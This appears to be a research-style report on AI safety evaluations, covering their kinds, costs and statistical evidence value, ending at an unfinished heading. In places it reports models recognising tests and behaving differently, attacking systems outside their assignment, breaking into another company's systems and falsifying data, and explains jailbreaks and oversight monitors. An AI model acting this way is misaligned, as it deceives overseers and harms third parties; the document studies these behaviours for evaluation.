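# What AI safety evaluations cost, how fast they report and how long their results last

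## The five kinds of evaluation and the decisions they inform

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI model could cause serious harm, and under what conditions. The models evaluated are mostly large language models, which produce text and, when connected to other software, can also write programs, search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers evaluate their own models. Governments and independent organisations also evaluate them, sometimes before release and with the developer's help. The harms they study include assistance with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting outside the control of the people responsible for them. The European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable ("frontier") models, and New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for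 Frontier AI Governance*).

Evaluations vary widely in how long they take. Measuring a model's performance on software tasks usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the nonprofit evaluator METR. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology, which took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026). A developer or government with a limited budget cannot run every kind of evaluation, so it has to ask what each would add to what it already knows and whether the results would arrive in time to inform its decisions.

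### The five kinds

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a fixed rule for scoring a model's output. Evaluators observe only that output, such as an answer to an exam question, a program that works or fails, or a refusal. Because the tasks and scoring stay the same, anyone can compare this year's model with last year's. Companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits build and run benchmarks.

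Some benchmarks, such as a virology exam or a set of programming jobs, measure what a model can do. Others measure what it tends to do, for example by giving it chances to lie or exceed its permissions. To measure ability, evaluators have to draw out the model's best performance by choosing suitable tools and adjusting the instructions, which is called elicitation. To measure tendencies, they need to see its ordinary behaviour, which is harder if the model can tell that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, warns that models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them. If a model knows it is being tested, a correct answer still shows that it can produce that answer, but honest behaviour is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

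Red teaming is an adaptive search, by people or software, for harmful or unwanted behaviour. The evidence is again the model's outputs, but each attempt depends on how the last one went. A typical exercise looks for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model past its own safety restrictions. The searchers may be a developer's employees, outside specialists such as biologists or security researchers, or another AI model. They test what the model does when somebody is trying hard to make it misbehave. Any harmful output they find is evidence about the model, but a failure to find one partly reflects how they searched. Bengio and colleagues note that the makeup of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. A red team's successful attacks become a benchmark if someone saves them and replays them unchanged on the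 next model, with a scoring rule.

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal computations to find properties its outputs may not show. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Auditors search those numbers for patterns that accompany, for example, deception or the model's recognition of a test. This requires access to the model's internals, so for most leading models the auditors are either the developer's own researchers or outsiders the developer lets in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four such outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. The method is new. Anthropic began analysing internals in 2025 to study its models' awareness of their situation, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged such methods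 uncommon and not known to be competitive with other evaluation methods.

The word "audit" is also used much more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an independent check of a company's safety and security claims, which can cover governance records, staff interviews and protection against theft as well as the models themselves. Such a check could include an interpretability audit or any of the other kinds of evaluation.

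A human uplift study is an experiment comparing what people achieve with a model and without it. The usual design is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which participants get the model and the others work with ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference in results estimates the model's effect. These studies measure human performance, which matters because a model may be able to give the right answer while its user fails to ask for it, doesn't believe it, or cannot carry it out by hand. Of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about such studies, 13 worked at universities or independent research institutions and only one at an AI company. The interviewers attributed the shortage of company staff more to limits on disclosure than to lack of interest.

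Organizations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute applies the term to bad actors attempting harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means improvement from one model version to the next. The word also implies that access to a model helps people, though it can leave them no better off or slow them down.

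Field monitoring means collecting evidence from a model's real use, inside the developer or by the public. This evidence includes records of what a model did while working on a company's own code, conversations that an automatic filter flagged, and incident reports. It shows what happens when a model is used among people and systems that no test designer chose. Developers do most of the monitoring because they hold the records, while outsiders depend on incident reports and whatever the developers share. Monitoring is also a safeguard when, for example, a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon. It becomes an evaluation when somebody counts and studies what the filter caught and asks what it missed. OpenAI lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, along with model evaluations, outside research and expert consultation.

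### The decisions that results feed

Evaluation results inform five decisions: whether to continue training a model, whether to let the developer's own staff use it, whether to release it to the public, whether to strengthen its safeguards, and whether to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own protections. Questions about safeguards arise at all three stages.

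Continuing training is the newest of these decisions to attract formal rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI overhauled its safety framework in August 2026, while its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) was on hold. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such frontier run. Evaluating a model for this decision is awkward because further training will soon replace the version that evaluators test.

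The decision to use a model internally is easy to overlook because no customer has the model yet. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise from a model that never reaches the public, and employees may give it access to code, data and computing equipment. Outsiders are badly placed to judge this decision because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell, and independent researchers can't test systems they lack access to.

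A developer can follow a formal procedure when it uses evaluation results to decide whether to release a model to the public. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in April 2025 and has since revised, one report covered whether a model had crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and another covered whether its safeguards worked. An internal advisory group reviewed both reports, assessed the remaining risk, and made a recommendation to the company's leadership. A developer can also limit a release by starting with a small group of users or by offering the model only through an online service that it controls.

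Decisions to strengthen safeguards often follow if-then commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to add certain protections if a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example from September 2026. Evaluations led the company to conclude that its Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, which required stronger safeguards. Developers may also add safeguards without a positive finding. In 2025, several did so because their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, according to Bengio and colleagues. An evaluation strong enough to rule it out would have been useful to those companies, because safeguards take work to build and sometimes block legitimate users.

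Field monitoring matters most for the decision to withdraw a model, because the reason to withdraw it is often a problem nobody saw before people began using it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off all users or only the accounts that are misusing it.

### What can be reversed

A developer that can easily reverse a decision can act on weaker evidence and correct mistakes later. METR applies this reasoning to uplift trials, which are too slow to run before every release. It proposes running them perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks to assess each new model in between. If a trial then shows more danger than the benchmarks indicated, the developer tightens the safeguards on the model already in use. METR says this plan fails if a release can't be rolled back, the stakes between trials are too high, or the next trial is too far off.

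Most of the five decisions pass this test reasonably well. A developer can pause training and resume it, and can take a model away from its staff. It can also change a publicly available model, provided that it has kept the model's weights to itself. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and a "closed" model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Its users send requests to the developer's servers, so a repair reaches all of them at once. (The repair may still be unwelcome. Businesses that have built products on the model face disruption when it changes.)

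Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, copy it and run it privately. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy or already have one. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. The developer can release an improved version but cannot make people adopt it.

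If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, all the evidence meant to influence that decision has to exist before release, because later findings can at best help others prepare. Field monitoring, which gives the developer of a closed model a second chance to find problems, is much less useful here because the developer no longer sees what people do with the model. Evaluators must also test the model as an attacker might alter it, not just as the developer publishes it. OpenAI did this for the open-weight models it released in 2025, retraining versions for harmful purposes and reporting that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. A cautious developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights afterwards.

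Some people argue that an open release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A new open model may add little if an equally capable one is already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues accept this as one approach but warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

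Decisions about closed models are not perfectly reversible either. If someone steals the weights, the closed model becomes something like an open one, so the developer's ability to correct a mistake later depends on its security. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face, during internal tests before any release.

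### Money, calendar time and scarce staff

An evaluation has a fixed cost, which is what it takes to build it once, and a marginal cost, which is what it takes to apply it to one more model. For a benchmark, the fixed cost covers writing the tasks, checking them and, often, paying skilled people to attempt them for comparison. Running the finished benchmark on another model costs much less. For an uplift trial, the fixed cost covers designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. METR observes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there, but a model that appears after the trial has ended needs new participants. Marginal costs make up a larger share of the total for red teaming, at least when people do the searching, because they have to repeat the search for each new model.

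An evaluation with a high fixed cost is easier to justify if it stays useful long enough to be run on many models. According to METR, models have overtaken most biology benchmarks within months. Someone then has to pay to build a harder one.

More money can speed up some tests by buying more computers, but it doesn't make cells in a laboratory dish grow faster, and ethics committees meet on their own schedule. Even METR's software tasks take one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take about a day. Most of the time goes on setting up access, restarting failed runs and having people check suspicious results. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment.

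Skilled staff can be scarcer than either. METR considers a shortage of talent, especially people good at running operations, a greater obstacle to more uplift trials than cost. It also skips some model releases entirely because its capacity is limited. An organisation with ample funds but only one experienced team still has to choose which study that team will run.

The cheapest evaluation is not always the best value. Suppose a developer has to decide whether a closed model needs tighter safeguards against biological misuse, and it already has a biology exam that costs almost nothing to run again. When models scored below human experts, a low score was a reason to think that the model could not help much. Now that models beat experts on most such exams, the next model will score highly whether or not it could help a novice do laboratory work. The developer can predict the result and would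 make the same decision after seeing it, so the exam is not worth even its low cost. An uplift trial costs far more to set up, but it could show either that the model helps novices or that it doesn't, and the developer might tighten or relax the safeguards accordingly.

A more expensive evaluation is not always more useful. If an open-weight model is due for release next week, a trial that produces results next year cannot affect the decision to release it, while two days of red teaming might find a flaw serious enough to stop the release. The value of an evaluation also depends on which ones the developer has already run. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, even across different subjects, so a team that has run three benchmarks may learn very little from a fourth.

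## How much evidence a test result carries

A test result is evidence of danger or safety only if dangerous and acceptable models produce it at different rates. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the result if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is acceptable. When every new model, dangerous or not, passes a biology exam, a pass has a ratio close to 1.

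An evaluator multiplies the odds that the model was dangerous before the test by the likelihood ratio of the result. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes a test that acceptable models pass eight times as often as dangerous ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/8. The new odds are 1 to 32, a probability of about 3%. A result with a ratio of 8 would have raised the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.

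One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds, so likelihood ratios of 8 and 1/8 both carry three bits. The number of bits is the absolute value of log₂ of the ratio. When two tests are independent, their ratios multiply, so bits that favor the same conclusion add up. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together provide less evidence than the sum of their separate bits.

### What a clean result is worth

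Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this measure to clean results, in which a model gets through a whole set of prompts without one harmful output. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful outputs to a fraction p₁ of prompts and an acceptable model to a smaller fraction p₀. A model that fails at rate p gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the dangerous model's chance by the acceptable model's gives

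likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate, p₀, at half the dangerous rate, p₁, because a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a dangerous model has a 0.5% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and an acceptable model has a 7.4% chance. The ratio of those chances is 0.073, or 3.8 bits of evidence, so a clean result would lower the evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 1.8%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%. The ratio is then 0.77, or 0.38 bits, and the probability falls only from 20% to 16%.

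For rare harms, the number of bits of evidence is roughly n(p₁ − p₀)/0.69, so it takes ten times as many prompts to get the same evidence about a harm that is ten times rarer. The table gives Kaur's figures, each of which compares a dangerous rate with half that rate.

| Dangerous rate | Clean result on 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts | Prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold |
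|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits towards acceptable | 2.8 bits towards acceptable | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards acceptable | 0.63 bits towards dangerous | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards dangerous | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits towards acceptable | 1.0 bit towards dangerous | 460,514 |

Whether a tenfold cut is enough depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one. Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result cuts the odds by less than half if the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare. The true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured.

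Comparing each rate with its half makes the evidence look weaker than some other comparisons would. If an acceptable model never failed, a clean result on 520 prompts would carry 0.75 bits of evidence against a dangerous rate of 0.1%, which is twice as much as before but still not enough to halve the odds that the model is dangerous.

A test with no failures also puts an upper limit on the failure rate, whatever the number of prompts. By the rule of three, which Kaur takes from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*, no failures in n trials means that the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, which gives np ≈ 3 when p is small.) For 520 prompts, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. A developer can honestly publish this limit for any harm, but it doesn't distinguish a rate of one in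 10,000 from one in 20,000, since both are far below it.

In the column for a single failure, finding one harmful output is evidence that the model is acceptable when the dangerous rate is 1%. In 520 prompts, a dangerous model should fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure is below both expected counts but closer to the acceptable model's. For rarer harms, one failure is evidence that the model is dangerous, and below a certain rate it is stronger evidence of danger than a clean result is of acceptability. When the acceptable rate p₀ is half the dangerous rate p₁, that threshold for p₁ is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. It is 0.13%, or one in 750, for 520 prompts and about seven in a million for 100,000.

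All this concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether it can produce a dangerous output at all, one failure that the evaluator can reproduce nearly settles it, while a clean result on a rare harm provides almost no evidence. Kaur warns against comparing the evidence on one question with the evidence on the other. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 0.1%, that comparison would make a single failure look about eighteen times as strong as a clean result, when on the same question it is only 1.7 times as strong.

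### Why a high attack success rate can be worthless

The same formula covers red teaming if p₁ and p₀ are the chances that a whole search finds harm in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one. If a search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence for a harm with a dangerous rate of 0.1%.

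A trial here is a whole campaign of prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting prompts instead of campaigns. Campaigns also cost far more than prompts, so few evaluators will have many trials to count.

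How informative a search is depends on its discrimination, the gap between its success rates against dangerous models and against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its result provides no evidence about which kind a model is. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a success provides less than a tenth of a bit of evidence. An attack success rate, the usual headline figure of a red-teaming exercise, gives only one of the two rates.

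Repeated attempts alone can raise a success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, while the second was scored on a single response. The paper also reports that when plain harmful requests were put to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each on a setting that makes its output highly random, 83% of them eventually got through with no jailbreak. If an unacceptable model complies with a request 1% of the time, 392 attempts will produce at least one success with 98% probability. An acceptable model that complies half as often, 0.5% of the time, will still do so at least once with 86% probability, so a success carries only about 0.2 bits of evidence that a model is unacceptable.

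To find out how often a search succeeds against dangerous models, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability or tendency. If the search fails on the control too, its failure on the new model is not evidence that the new model is safe. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the search's results on them.

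An older model's failures can show that a test is able to catch a behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, describes a test in which a model faces a very hard hacking exercise and could cheat by attacking nearby systems outside its assignment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. If Astra were as prone to such attacks as Sol, it would have had a 44.6% chance of getting through any one run without one. A single clean run therefore gives about 1.2 bits of evidence that a model never attacks, rather than attacking as often as Sol. Ten independent clean runs would give about 12 bits.

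Those bits only count against the hypothesis that Astra is as bad as Sol. A model that attacked once in a thousand runs would pass just as easily as one that never did. OpenAI cautions that the test involved two planted systems and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A short test can easily miss a rare failure. In another result from the same document, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, gave Astra a simulated research task and caught it falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no failures.

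### When prompts are not independent

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request several times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts provide less evidence than 520 independent trials. The standard correction calculates an effective sample size by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and AdvBench's 520 prompts count as about 153. The evidence from a clean result at a 1% rate falls from 3.8 bits to roughly 1.1. Kaur calls using the effective sample size in place of the number of prompts a rough approximation, though a fuller statistical model also shows that clustering weakens a clean result.

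Repeated answers to one prompt form a cluster too. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 describes a test of 328 prompts with five sampled answers each, 1,640 in all. Four prompts were reported to have drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. The published counts are not enough to work out the failure rate per answer, which is the rate users would experience.

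Failure rates also vary widely between prompts, which a single overall rate doesn't show. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one. Rewording a request without adversarial intent could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who asks each question once therefore learns about common failures but almost nothing about rare ones.

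### Assumed rates and measured ones

Nearly all of Kaur's figures above are calculated from assumed rates. The benchmark sizes are real, but Kaur chose the harm rates, and made up the campaigns' success rates to show how the formula behaves. Kaur also made some measurements, comparing the wording of benchmark prompts with that of real users' questions and reviewing nine documents that AI developers had published about their models. Only one harm rate in those documents was reported with both an exact numerator and denominator.

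Rates measured elsewhere suggest the assumptions are reasonable for at least some harms. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks with both models and had an automatic monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, rates of 0.135% and 0.063%. The difference is close to the halving Kaur assumes, and the rates are close to the one at which 520 prompts provide little evidence. If a dangerous model and an acceptable one had these rates, a clean result on 520 such tasks would provide about half a bit of evidence.

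But a monitor can flag harmless outputs or miss harmful ones, and these scoring errors affect the formula's result. A scorer that misses half of the harmful outputs halves both rates, which reduces the evidence from the clean result from 3.8 bits to 1.9. Errors can also differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and a scorer scores 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

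### Test prompts and real use

Even a correctly scored result describes only the prompts in the test. It doesn't establish any limit on how often the model will fail in use unless there is some reason to think that real users send similar prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and a benchmark of attacks ought to look different from them. The relevant comparison for misuse is with real attackers' prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

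To predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, developers can start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that OpenAI's users had had with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, these simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 times for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which occurred 35 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. An error of that size would move a harm more than a full row down Kaur's table.

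Real conversations also help reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify which transcripts came from tests, it flagged 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations but only about 5% of real conversations. Dangerous models that behave well whenever they recognise a test are harder to tell from acceptable ones. The search that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones would catch only 45% of dangerous models if they recognised it half the time and then behaved perfectly. Finding nothing would then be worth 0.7 bits instead of 3.2. A positive control won't reveal this loss if the control is worse at spotting tests than the model under evaluation.

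Apollo saw Astra mention being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI checked whether such awareness explained Astra's improvement over Sol in the replayed coding tasks. When it excluded every case in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning.

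A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also weaken the evidence from failures. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked external software projects and often remarked that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it suspects this, the failures are weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real setting. The institute has not yet determined whether that is the case.

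### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Kaur's limit on what a benchmark can establish assumes that the evaluator draws independent outputs and counts the failures. Kaur thinks the most important open question about the result is whether cleverer methods could beat this limit in the rarest cases. Several 2026 papers have made progress on part of that question.

Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful outputs, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. The method matched brute-force counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, estimating failure rates of around one in 10,000 from about 500 samples.

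Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated even lower failure rates in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Their running example is a small model trained to write a more secure piece of code. Two thousand samples typically contained no failures before or after the training, so they could not tell by counting whether it had worked. They exaggerated the difference between the two versions in the unsafe direction until failures were common, measured the failure rate there, and extrapolated back. With about 1,000 labelled outputs at a time, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct counts. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using a second version by repeatedly shifting effort to half-finished outputs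 that seem likely to end in failure.

These methods weaken Kaur's conclusion for evaluators with deep access to a model. The two methods that use an altered or earlier version of the model need the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which outsiders often can't see. Reichherzer and colleagues tested theirs on one small model writing short pieces of code. The methods also estimate how often a model fails on prompts the evaluator already has, and do not find the prompt that a determined attacker would use.

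### The evidence in one result and the average over all of them

The bits in this section measure the evidence from a single observed result. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by Shannon's mutual information, which is also in bits but averages over every result the experiment might give. It measures how much the experiment should reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. An evaluator deciding which test to run needs this kind of average, because nobody knows the result yet.

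The evidence from a single result, measured by the likelihood ratio, can differ greatly from the test's mutual information. If the search succeeds 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% under the other, either result carries 3.2 bits of evidence. For an evaluator who starts at even odds, though, the search's mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed one bit here, because that is the total uncertainty between two equally likely hypotheses.

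For AdvBench the gap is much wider. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 3.8 bits, but the mutual information is only about 0.03 bits when the evaluator records just whether the result was clean. An acceptable model fails at least once in 520 prompts 93% of the time, so evaluators will rarely get the strong evidence of safety that Kaur's formula predicts. They can recover some of the lost information by recording the number of failures.

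## When a result is worth paying for

Unlike mutual information, the value of information depends on what a decision-maker will do with a test's result. It measures the losses that the result helps them avoid. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out its mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard of Stanford developed it into "information value theory" in 1966.

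*The Value of Information in War* explains Howard's theory with an umbrella. Someone in a $500 suit faces a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin the suit, so going out without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. An umbrella costs $10, so it is better to buy one. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy an umbrella only when rain was coming, at an expected cost of $1. The forecast is therefore worth $9, which is called the expected value of perfect information. Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. The average value of an imperfect forecast is called its expected value of sample information, and it can't be more than $9.

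The net gain is the value of the information minus the cost of getting it. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, which considers whether to run a further medical trial, subtracts both the trial's price and the cost of delaying a decision while it runs.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost $500 million, delaying an acceptable one would cost $20 million, and the two correct decisions would cost nothing. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10% × $500 million, or $50 million. Delaying it has an expected loss of 90% × $20 million, or $18 million, so the developer should delay. A perfect test would prevent both mistakes, so it would be worth $18 million.

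Now suppose the developer can buy a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 10% of acceptable ones. The developer would delay the model after an alarm and release it after an all-clear. There is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it, which adds $10 million to the expected loss. There is a 9% chance of a false alarm, which adds $1.8 million. The total is $11.8 million, compared with $18 million without the test, so this "80/10" test is worth $6.2 million before subtracting its price.

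A "60/10" test catches 60% of dangerous models and has the same 10% false alarm rate. If the developer released the model after every all-clear, its expected loss would be $21.8 million, with $20 million from missed dangers and $1.8 million from false alarms. Always delaying has an expected loss of $18 million. The developer should delay the release regardless of the test result, so the test is worth nothing.

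For any test, with a prior probability of danger p, a loss D from releasing a dangerous model and a loss d from delaying an acceptable one, the calculation is

value of a test = min[pD, (1 − p)d] − Σ min[p · P(r | dangerous) · D, (1 − p) · P(r | acceptable) · d]

where the sum runs over every result r that the test can give. The value is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the result.

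Kaur derives the release rule from the loss ratio L, which is D divided by d. Here L is 25, so the developer should release the model only if the odds of danger are 1 to 25 or lower, a probability of 3.8%. To justify release, an all-clear needs a likelihood ratio no higher than 1 divided by the product of L and the prior odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the threshold is 0.36, or about 1.5 bits of evidence. An all-clear from the 80/10 test has a ratio of 0.22 and lowers the probability of danger to 2.4%. One from the 60/10 test has a ratio of 0.44 and lowers it only to 4.7%, which is too high for release.

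The required evidence grows quickly with the loss ratio. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts at even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay. To justify release, a test result must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, meaning it is at most 1% as likely under a dangerous model as under an acceptable one. If an acceptable model fails half as often as a dangerous one, a benchmark with no failures needs 915 prompts to reach that threshold when the dangerous model's failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

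Evidence strong enough to change the decision can still be worth little if it is rare. If dangerous models fail on 1% of AdvBench prompts and acceptable models on 0.5%, a clean result provides well over the 1.5 bits of evidence the developer needs, but few acceptable models would get one. Running the benchmark and releasing only after a clean result is worth $1.1 million. If the developer also releases after one or two failures, 52% of acceptable models and 11% of dangerous ones pass, and the benchmark is worth $3.9 million. If both failure rates are ten times lower, even a clean result is too weak to justify release, so the benchmark is worth nothing for this decision.

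A low price can make a worthless test look like good value. At a prior of 10%, the 80/10 test provides 0.16 bits of mutual information and the 60/10 test provides 0.09. If the 80/10 test costs $1 million and the 60/10 test costs $100,000, the 60/10 test provides more than five times as many bits per dollar. But the developer would lose $100,000 by buying the 60/10 test, while the 80/10 test would bring a net gain of $5.2 million.

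*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) links a signal's value to its information in bits in one special case. If the decision is to state a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turns out to be true, the signal's value equals its mutual information with the outcome. A developer choosing between release and delay faces a different kind of loss. Evidence that lowers its estimate of the risk from 10% to 5% has no value to it, because it would delay either way.

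### Tests that are better for everyone

The value of a test depends on the user's prior and losses, but one test can be at least as valuable as another to every user. The mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that this happens exactly when someone who had only the first test's results could imitate the second test by adding random noise to them, which statisticians call "garbling".

The 60/10 test is equivalent to the 80/10 test with random errors added. An evaluator could run the 80/10 test, cancel 26% of the alarms at random and turn a random 3% of the all-clears into alarms. This would produce alarms on 60% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. So no decision-maker should prefer the 60/10 test unless it is cheaper. By the same reasoning, a count of failures is at least as useful as a report of whether the result was clean, since anyone with the count can work out whether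 it was.

Most pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. For example, a "60/1" test catches 60% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable ones. Adding noise to either this test or the 80/10 test can't produce the other. The table shows how the value of each test changes with the prior, keeping the losses at $500 million and $20 million.

| Test | Mutual information at a 10% prior | Value at a 10% prior | Value at a 1% prior |
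|---|---|---|---|
| 80/10 | 0.16 bits | $6.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 60/10 | 0.09 bits | $0 | $1.0 million |
| 60/1 | 0.19 bits | $0 | $2.8 million |

At a 10% prior, the 60/1 test has the most mutual information of the three but is worth nothing. Without a test the developer would delay release, and only a convincing negative result would change that decision. This test misses too many dangerous models for its negative results to be convincing. At a 1% prior, the developer would release without a test, so a test is useful for its alarms. The 60/1 test is the best of the three here because it rarely stops an acceptable model.

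Evaluations of different kinds are even harder to rank. A biology exam and a jailbreak search measure different things, so adding noise to the result of one can't produce the result of the other. The better purchase depends on the decision the developer faces and what it would do without a test.

### A result that stopped a release

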